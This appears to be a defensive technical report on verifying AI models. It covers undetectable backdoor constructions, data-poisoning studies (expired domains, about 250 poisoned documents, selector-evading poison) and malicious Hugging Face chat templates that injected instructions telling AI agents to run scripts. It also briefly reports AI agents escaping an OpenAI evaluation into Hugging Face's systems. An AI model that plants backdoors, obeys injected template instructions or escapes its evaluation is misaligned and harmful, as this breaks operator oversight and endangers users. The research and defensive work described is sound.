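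The random-features example also has a problem. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa observe that the 2022 definitions do not require the key to give its owner any advantage over an outsider. They define a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples the key provides with the best ones an efficient outsider can find. A strength above one means the key gives an advantage. The lattice-based backdoor has a strength below one, so an outsider can find better adversarial examples without the key.

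This weakens the example considerably. An efficient attack that works on the backdoored models must work about as often on the honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. So the honest random-features models were not robust at that budget either, and a certifier would be right to refuse to certify them. The construction still proves that tampering can go undetected by every efficient white-box test, but it does not provide the robust training method that the four-step argument needs.

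### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that stays undetectable however much computing power the tester has. They measure the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, even with all the weights and unlimited time. For a network whose first layer reduces n input values to m, this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is small when m is much smaller than n.

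The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints. The first layer must be a compressing matrix of normally distributed random numbers that stays fixed during training. The later layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor. The inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range, as pixel values are. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that each constraint has precedents. For example, random compressing matrices are a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving distances, and some developers limit stretching to improve robustness.

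To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a random vector z made of +1s and −1s, then draws the first-layer matrix A so that Az is almost zero. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z are nearly identical after the first layer, and the later layers cannot move them far apart. Every input x therefore produces almost the same output as x + z. Finding any comparable pair without knowing z is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography.

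With this backdoor, distant inputs produce unusually close outputs, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far. Such a model could still satisfy a claim that its predictions stay the same within a perturbation budget. The backdoor threatens systems that have to tell inputs apart, such as one that matches faces, because the backdoor's owner could make two different inputs look alike to the model.

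One weak test is to add up the squared entries of the matrix, since the sum is slightly lower on average if the matrix is backdoored. But with n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the difference is only about 0.02 standard deviations, and the theorem shows that no test can do much better.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns 784-pixel clothing photographs into lists of numbers for comparison, and whose first layer reduces 784 values to 256. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, which would be a large advantage for a tester, and they leave a precise estimate to later work. In another trial, with n = 100 and m = 10, the key reduced the length of Az to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three algorithms without the key reached 0.03. A key that strong is outside the theorem's scope, so a tester with unlimited time might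 detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail.

The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary classifiers. A final layer that reduces hundreds of values to ten class scores loses information, so it can't be bi-Lipschitz. The key would still work on such a network, but the proof that outsiders cannot find equally good pairs would not apply.

### Practical image classifiers and language models

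Two papers from May 2026 apply the idea to models closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) take a finished image classifier, add a faint signal along a secret direction in its fully connected layers, and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time on a small convolutional network, 93.5% on ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a Vision Transformer. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that detecting the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

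The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the same kind of noise but no signal. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would not naturally produce this noisy copy. A test could detect the noise without contradicting the theorem. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the noisy copy computes the same function as the original, under a condition on how confident the original's predictions are, so a detector that rejects the copy is rejecting a clean model. This reply is fair if suppliers have an innocent reason to add noise to their weights. A verifier who has prohibited such noise in advance can treat it as a warning sign.

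The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. If the noisy copy behaves like the original, a drop of several points would be enough to distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy copy. If the noise alone causes the drop, the copy and the original are not equivalent. Either way, the proof describes what happens as networks grow and may not apply to the larger losses measured in these experiments.

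Any trained classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another. Eggen and colleagues strengthen one of these, rather than adding a foreign signal, so that a small change to the input can push it across the class boundary. The finished model has the usual architecture and differs from the clean one only in its output layer. They report high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs for ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. They show that detection amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can do this in practice when no clean model is available for comparison.

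For language models the results are more theoretical. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that the supplier obfuscates every model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. Under the assumption that every model is obfuscated, white-box undetectable backdoors exist for any training method, including a robust one. This completes the four-step argument for certifiers that read the weights. Extending the result to language models also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The method is far too slow to use today, and even honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits.

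| Construction | Models covered | Tests that fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient tests by query | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | One hidden layer of random features | All efficient tests | Hard lattice problems, or sparse PCA for ReLU units |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if obfuscated before release | All efficient tests | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions |
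| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | All efficient tests, compared with a noisy copy | Sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18, Vision Transformer | Conjectured: all practical tests | No proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed, random, compressing first layer | All tests, apart from a small advantage | Proved without a hardness assumption |

### Settings in which detection is possible

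All these results concern a tester who has to judge a model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their defender sees the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

The task can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker produces a function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which pair it received.

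With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is proportional to ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and equals the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the product is one in a million. The defender is almost always right when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but can do little better than guess when ε is much larger than that.

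The defender can win by learning the function again. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. A small sample will probably miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the function's answer, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority answer differs from the model's, the input is probably the trigger.

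This defence can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, checking how deep in the tree the input ends up is even faster. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must sit behind a long chain of conditions, and a random input rarely gets that far in a tree without a backdoor. But for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, there is no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so the same result applies to neural networks in general. The question is still open for shallow circuits.

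These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that attackers who could choose the trigger could easily insert a backdoor that nobody can detect. Real attackers usually do choose it. The company in the loan example wants to alter applications in a way it has designed, so these results would not protect the bank. They apply to an attacker who needs the model to fail on a case that comes up by chance.

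### Checks that the theorems leave standing

In every construction above, the attacker writes the weights or supplies the random numbers, and none works through poisoned data alone. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could be undetectable in their sense, because known statistical methods pick up traces of it. Scanning a model for triggers is therefore still worthwhile against outsiders who can only tamper with data and against suppliers who use cruder methods. A clean scan is much weaker evidence against a backdoor planted by a skilled supplier who controlled the whole training run.

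A verifier who has a trusted copy of the original classifier can also still see immediately that its weights have changed, however well the attacker has hidden the reason. A partial reference, such as a public base model, can help too. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) considers a third-party adapter, a small set of weight changes for a public language model. The impossibility results do not prevent a supplier from proving that the adapter has a particular structure relative to the public model. Such a proof can exclude one class of hidden behaviour without anyone having to judge whether the adapter looks trustworthy.

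A verifier can also restrict what suppliers may deliver, because undetectability is always relative to a training method. Forbidding obfuscated networks, unexplained circuits and added noise is easier than interpreting them, and would exclude several of the constructions in the table. It would not exclude the one that changes only the random numbers. To exclude that one, the verifier has to supply the randomness or obtain proof that it was genuine.

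Finally, a verifier can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding noise to each input before it reaches the model. Adding noise works only against triggers that are small compared with the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

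## Checking which model was delivered and who made it

A robustness result covers only the files that the tester had. Checking which files arrived and who published them costs little compared with testing them, so a verifier should do it first:

1. Identify the exact version, not just the model's name.
2. Compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every file and keep it.
3. Check any signature against an identity that the verifier has other reasons to trust.
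4. List every component that affects the output, including the ones that aren't weights.
5. Prefer file formats that cannot run code.
6. Record which base model the files came from and what each party did to it.

These checks catch impostors and files that someone changed after publication. They would not catch Snoogle, the fictional supplier of the loan classifier, because it would deliver the file it intended to, correctly signed.

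### Versions and hashes

A model's name on a hosting site usually points to whatever its owner uploaded last. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history, and every saved state (a commit) has its own identifier. A buyer who requests a commit by its identifier gets the same files each time.

A hash lets users check a model file's contents without relying on the host. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same one. Pinning a model means recording its commit and hashes and refusing anything that doesn't match.

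A pinned hash shows that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the hash. It can't show that they were ever the right bytes, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. The hash therefore needs to come from somewhere other than the download page, because anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. An auditor's report is a good place for it. If the report gives no hashes, a buyer can't tell whether the auditor tested the files the buyer received.

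A verifier can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. This fails for trained weights because repeating the training run produces different weights. But converting the same weights to another format usually produces an identical file each time. A buyer offered a stranger's conversion of a well-known model can therefore repeat the conversion from the developer's original weights and compare the two files, or simply use their own conversion.

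### Components and file formats

A language model usually arrives as several parts, and a change to any of them can make a robustness claim false.

| Component | Purpose | What tampering could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the network's behaviour | Lower robustness or add a backdoor |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model reads | Make the model read a word as something else |
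| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives | Insert instructions that the user never sees |
| Adapter | Applies a small set of changes to the weights | Add a backdoor to a clean base model |
| Loading code | Builds the network and reads the files | Run any program on the buyer's machine |

The chat template, a small program that is easy to overlook, can create a backdoor without any change to the model's weights, so a search of the weights would not find it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) cites laboratory tests of backdoored templates on 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run a model). Some of the templates did nothing until a trigger phrase appeared in the conversation.

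File formats differ in what they can hold besides a model's weights. Python's pickle format, which many older PyTorch models use, can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file. Safetensors holds only numbers and their descriptions, and its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the declared weights. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on a personal computer, puts the weights and the chat template in one file, and the programs that load it ignore any extra data at the end. Safetensors is safer in this respect, but a safetensors model still has a chat template in a separate file, so someone who hashes only the weights would miss a change to the template.

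A safe format for the weights doesn't help if the repository also supplies code to load them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, published in November 2026, whose loading code stole credentials before reading any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day.

Libraries normally don't run a repository's own code unless the user allows it, but this safeguard can fail too. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three serious flaws in a library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. One flaw let an attacker change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Loading a fixed commit should prevent this, because both steps would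 use the same files. It would not have helped with another flaw, in which the check missed a file with an unexpected name. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden instructions in chat templates and hidden data at the end of GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, since one person can download a model several times and a download alone did no harm.

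Three of the models, with 482 downloads, came from an account called timdedid. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

The other two, with 1,946 downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. Each file already contained a Windows program for spying and stealing passwords, placed after the end of the model data, where nothing would read it. On 26 November Mir2k replaced the templates with ones containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran that command, it would extract and start the program.

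| What a buyer of a Mir2k model did | What the buyer had on 27 November |
|---|---|
| Followed the latest version | The hidden program and the template that activates it |
| Pinned the first upload | The hidden program and a clean template |
| Pinned the model for the first time after the change | The hidden program and the template that activates it, now fixed in place |

Pinning would therefore have protected early buyers from the second half of the attack but not the first. It would not have protected buyers of timdedid's models, whose templates were there from the start. Buyers also had to inspect the files. Templates are short enough to read, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends giving the inference engine a reviewed template instead of using the one in the file. The hidden program was harder for ordinary tools to detect, and ThreatRoundup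 reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found that Ollama, another distribution service, was still offering one of the files under a different name, with 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file from its hash without downloading it. Once somebody has identified a bad file, anyone can use its hash to find exact copies.

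The scan parsed 572,184 templates and looked for data where it shouldn't be, but it did not examine what any model had learned. Its rate of five models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, is therefore not an estimate of how many models have backdoors.

### If someone breaks into the host

Someone other than the owner might also change a file. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation were active inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that the company hosts). The company had also verified that its published software packages and container images were clean.

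On 27 July, the company published a follow-up report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the report confirms that the agents gained write access to source control, where the company keeps its own code. The company's review found no unauthorised changes there, and the published packages and images matched their expected hashes. The report also lists customer-facing models as unaffected.

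This is reassuring, but it is the victim's own account, and noze points out that no outside investigator has confirmed it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that finding no unauthorised package does not show that nobody could have written one. A buyer who had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could download it again and compare the hashes to find out whether it had changed. Someone who first downloaded it later would need a hash from the developer or an earlier user.

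### What signatures, provenance and bills of materials prove

A signature links a hash to the signer's identity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so changing a template invalidates the signature, just as changing a weight does.

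The signer can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, a free service that makes storing a key unnecessary. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains how Sigstore works. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email address or an automated GitHub workflow. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The signer signs the files and deletes the key. A timestamp or public log entry later shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

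The verifier has to decide in advance whose signature to expect, because a valid signature only identifies the signer. Mir2k, for example, could have validly signed its own models. KIberblick advises following the link to the model from the developer's official website, because a repository can use a famous model's name without any connection to that model's developer.

Signing systems can have flaws of their own. Chainguard found that an attacker who stole a single Sigstore login token could keep forging valid signatures indefinitely after the ten minutes had passed. It reported this on 22 November 2026, and the maintainers released fixes the same day. The public advisory followed on 3 December. Verifiers who check Sigstore signatures with older software need to update it.

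Provenance statements describe where a file came from, and the main framework for them is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that SLSA build provenance names the source repository, the commit and the automated workflow that built a file. A publish attestation records only which account or workflow uploaded the file.

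An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added support for AI models in 2023 and 2024. A bill can be useful even when the model's signature is valid. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a system that checked the bill at deployment and rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence.

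| Evidence | What the verifier learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody recorded | Who made it, and how |
| Model signature | Someone in control of a given identity or key signed these files | Whether the signer is honest, or a thief |
| Publish attestation | Which account or workflow uploaded the file | How the file came to exist |
| SLSA build provenance | Which code and workflow produced the file, according to the build service | Whether the code, data and workflow were harmless |
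| AI bill of materials | What the supplier declares to be in the model | Whether the list is complete and true |

A valid signature can therefore cover a poisoned model. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the result. And if attackers take over the signer, they can produce genuine-looking evidence for anything. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a project that publishes widely used image-recognition software. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release workflow with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations did not stop the attack, but they helped investigators work out where each release had come from.

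SLSA also fits models less well than it fits programs. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither SLSA nor in-toto, the format that usually carries its statements, can represent a model's ancestry properly. A model may descend from several others, trained by different organisations. (A later section covers attestations of the training itself.)

These standards are more established for software packages than for models. The JavaScript registry npm introduced provenance in April 2023, and since July 2025 it has generated provenance by default for projects that publish through its "trusted publishing" system. PyPI, the main Python registry, made attestations generally available in November 2024, though its own publishing tool produces publish attestations, not SLSA build provenance. Nesbitt also cites a study of 1,523 issues that developers raised about SLSA on GitHub, which found that the main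 obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication.

A model's signature protects only users who check it, and the evidence on whether developers do such checks in everyday practice is discouraging. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that used models with known security warnings. It found no sign, in the recurring patterns it extracted from this code, that anyone verified where a model had come from. The sample may include few careful developers, since they would avoid flagged models, and some projects may check their models elsewhere.

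### How problems spread to derivatives

Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial scanning database had flagged by January 2026. They found 21,313 references to 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in 5,040 public GitHub projects. The most frequently referenced was a small model from Hugging Face itself that developers mainly use in automated tests, so the totals overstate the number of risky deployments.

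They also traced the flagged models' descendants. Developers had further trained 136 of the flagged models, producing 419 new models with 22,963 total downloads. The database had flagged 43 of the 419. One widely used text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, had 24 descendants. Only four of these had moved to safetensors, and the rest kept the older file format that had caused the warning. Most of the 24 had never been scanned.

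The study probably undercounts descendants, because it relied on uploaders to label the base model. Someone hiding a model's origin can omit the label or name a different base. The warnings mostly concern suspicious network structures or files that could run hostile code, so the figures don't measure how often learned backdoors pass to derivatives. Still, they show that a warning attached to one model doesn't automatically reach the models built from it.

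A claim that a model is robust doesn't automatically apply to modified versions of it either. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that their safety restrictions had been removed. Many such models include the original model's name in their own, as did all five models in the November scan.

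A useful lineage record lists the commit and hash of the base model, followed by each later step, who performed it, and the hash of the result. If the base is public, the verifier can check part of this record by comparing the delivered weights with the base weights. For example, a supplier who claims to have changed only an adapter should be able to deliver a model whose other weights match the base exactly.

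### Testing a model behind an API

Many customers never receive any files. They send requests to an API, an interface through which the supplier's servers return the model's answers. The supplier can change what runs on those servers at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public changelog and could not select the earlier version.

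A customer can look for such changes by comparing the delivered model's answers with answers the auditor recorded during the audit or, if the weights are public, with answers from a pinned copy on the customer's own machine. Both sets of answers must be produced with the same prompts and settings. Because language models generate text partly at random, the customer has to compare how often different answers occur rather than whether two answers match.

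The number of questions needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the audited model answers correctly with probability p₁ and the served one with probability p₂. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of noticing the difference, each model must answer about

n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. A fall from 84% to 51% takes only 37 questions to detect, but a fall from 84% to 82% takes about 7,400. If the supplier sends just a tenth of requests to the worse model, the 33-point fall shrinks to 3.3 points on average, and detecting it takes about 2,800 questions. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, where the API reveals them, usually needs fewer queries because each response contains more information.

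A clear difference proves that something has changed, but not what. The supplier may have substituted another model, quantized the same one, added a hidden system prompt or adjusted a filter. Different hardware can also slightly alter the results. Any of these could still matter. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared one set of weights but differed greatly in what they refused, so the customer needs to know that both the weights and the safeguards are the ones that were audited.

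Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. A supplier that recognises the test questions can send them to the audited model and everything else to a cheaper one. Customers can make this harder by mixing test questions into ordinary traffic and changing them regularly. But this kind of comparison won't reveal a substitute that differs from the audited model only on inputs containing a secret trigger.

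Stronger evidence has to come from the supplier's side. Some processors can run a program in isolation and sign a statement of what they loaded. If that program also hashes the weights and safeguards it uses, the customer can compare those hashes with the ones in the audit report, much as they would for delivered files. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program. Most API customers today get no such statement.

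## Tracing the training data and looking for poison in it

Hashes and signatures identify the delivered files, but they don't show what the supplier trained the model on. If the supplier discloses the training data, good records can show where it came from. Finding poison in it is much harder, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor and some poison looks ordinary.

### What a data record should contain

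A usable record covers every item in the dataset and is detailed enough for someone else to repeat the checks.

| Entry | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Source, such as a web address, vendor or user account | To work out who could have altered the item |
| Date and time of capture | To compare the item with archived copies of the source |
| Hash of the item as captured | To detect any later change |
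| Licence | To know whether the supplier may use the item and show it to an auditor |
| Transformations, with the version of the code | To recreate the training copy from the captured one |
| Labeller or rater | To trace a pattern of wrong labels to one person or program |
| For synthetic data, the model that wrote it and its instructions | To look for traits that the model may have passed on |

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing each revision of a dataset and limiting who can change it. The guidance is not binding, so a verifier who wants these records has to require them in the contract.

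A verifier can audit the record by sampling. The supplier first hands over a hash of the whole record, so that any later edits can be detected. The verifier then picks entries at random, asks for the captured items, recomputes their hashes, repeats the transformations and has someone independent redo the labels. If n random entries contain no errors, the verifier can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 entries.

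This is a good way to catch careless or invented records, but it is far too coarse to find poison, since 0.1% of a collection of 260 million documents is 260,000.

An accurate record also doesn't prove that the supplier trained only on this data, a problem the next section covers. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would hold training data, license it to developers and check that they had used only the trust's copy. Their main aim was to share the profits of AI more widely, but the trust would also give verifiers a reference copy outside the supplier's control.

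### Why a list of web addresses is not a dataset

The curators of many large image datasets publish only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each developer downloads the images separately. Two developers who report using the same dataset may have trained on different images, and both sets may differ from what the curator saw.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how cheaply an attacker could poison a training dataset by buying expired domains listed in it.

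| Collection | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues showed that far fewer can do damage. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, kept the captions and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time. In a similar test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

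They also bought six expired domains per collection and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. But they found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack on the two collections they searched.

The Wikipedia snapshots that developers use to train language models have a related weakness. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps any that was on a page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed malicious edits could get into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

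Publishing a hash of each picture with its address stops the expired-domain attack, because the downloader can reject any picture that has changed. But this check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A hash that ignores small changes would keep these pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same hash as the original.

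Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. A supplier who trained on one of them before then, and kept only the list of URLs, can't show what the model learned from. The verifier should ask for an archived copy of the downloaded files. Even if the hashes match, a Wikipedia snapshot could still contain an attacker's edit.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

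Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage.

They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Including some extra runs on smaller and larger datasets, and three repeats of each setting, they trained 72 models. They used a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

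The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked. This second backdoor matters more for robustness claims because an ordinary jailbreak test would miss it.

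Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. They tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text. A verifier therefore cannot rely on 250 as a safe limit, but the experiments also do not prove that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model.

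Still, the number shows what a data audit is up against. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Suppose an average document has 1,000 tokens. The corpus then has about 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. If an auditor reads n random documents out of N, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

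P = 1 − (1 − 250/N)^n

The last column below assumes that 250 documents would also be enough in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which nobody has shown.

| Documents read | Chance with 260 billion tokens | Chance with 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 62% | 1.7% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 15% |

At one minute each, one person would need about eight working years to read a million documents. The auditor also has to recognise the poison, which is easy with gibberish but not with well-written text.

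Fine-tuning sets are much easier to audit. Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the about 6,000 examples used to fine-tune a jailbreak classifier, so a random sample of 300 would include at least one poisoned example about 95% of the time.

Records of sources help here, because they let the auditor concentrate on places where an outsider could have added text. If all 250 documents came from one website that contributed 10,000 pages, reading 100 random pages from that site would turn up at least one of them 92% of the time. An attacker can spread the documents over many sites, but that takes more work. (Some training methods can guarantee a prediction against a limited number of poisoned samples, as a later section explains.)

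### Filters and where they fail

Since nobody can read a whole corpus, developers use programs to remove suspicious items. One of the oldest methods removes outliers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a filter that keeps an example x with label y only if it is close enough to the average μ of its class:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tests a filter that removes training examples too far from the average of their class. The first test used a linear classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. When the filter used the true averages, no attack the paper tried raised the error rate above 4%. When it calculated the averages from the poisoned data, an attack could shift them and raise the error rate to 40%. On film reviews, just 3% poison raised the error rate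 from 12% to 23% even with the true averages, because text has many irrelevant features that poisoned examples can use to get past the filter. A verifier should therefore calculate the averages from an independent source of data, though even that won't be enough for every kind of data.

Spectral methods take a trained model's internal representation of each training example, find the direction in which these representations vary most, and remove the outliers along it. This works if the poisoned examples share a trigger that shifts their representations in the same direction, and if there are enough of them. To double the variance along a direction, poisoned examples that make up a share ε of the data must lie about 1/√ε standard deviations from the rest. That is 10 standard deviations if 1% of the data is poisoned, and 1,000 if one document in a million is.

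Quality selection scores each text for features such as clear writing and educational value, and keeps the highest-scoring texts. Overtly harmful text often scores badly, although the method isn't designed for security. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that several selectors removed much of the overtly harmful poison, but some survived even strict filtering. In one case the share of harmful examples rose because the selector discarded a larger proportion of the harmless ones. Malicious examples that looked harmless scored about the same as ordinary data.

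Li and colleagues then optimised poisoned examples to score well with the selector. When the selector discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the examples made from harmful text. Models trained on the selected data scored between 3.30 and 4.01 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. At these rates, if 1% of the original data is poisoned, about 9% of the selected data will be.

Safety classifiers check for harmful content directly, so they are less reliable on examples that seem innocent. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model.

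Influence estimates are more promising here because they are based on how an example affects the model rather than how it reads. The usual approach compares gradients, the directions in which different examples would push the model's weights. An example is suspect if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as those of known harmful examples. Li and colleagues found that some high-quality examples had such gradients, particularly in the lower and middle layers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether these comparisons can link insecure code in the training data to the harmful answers models later give on unrelated subjects.

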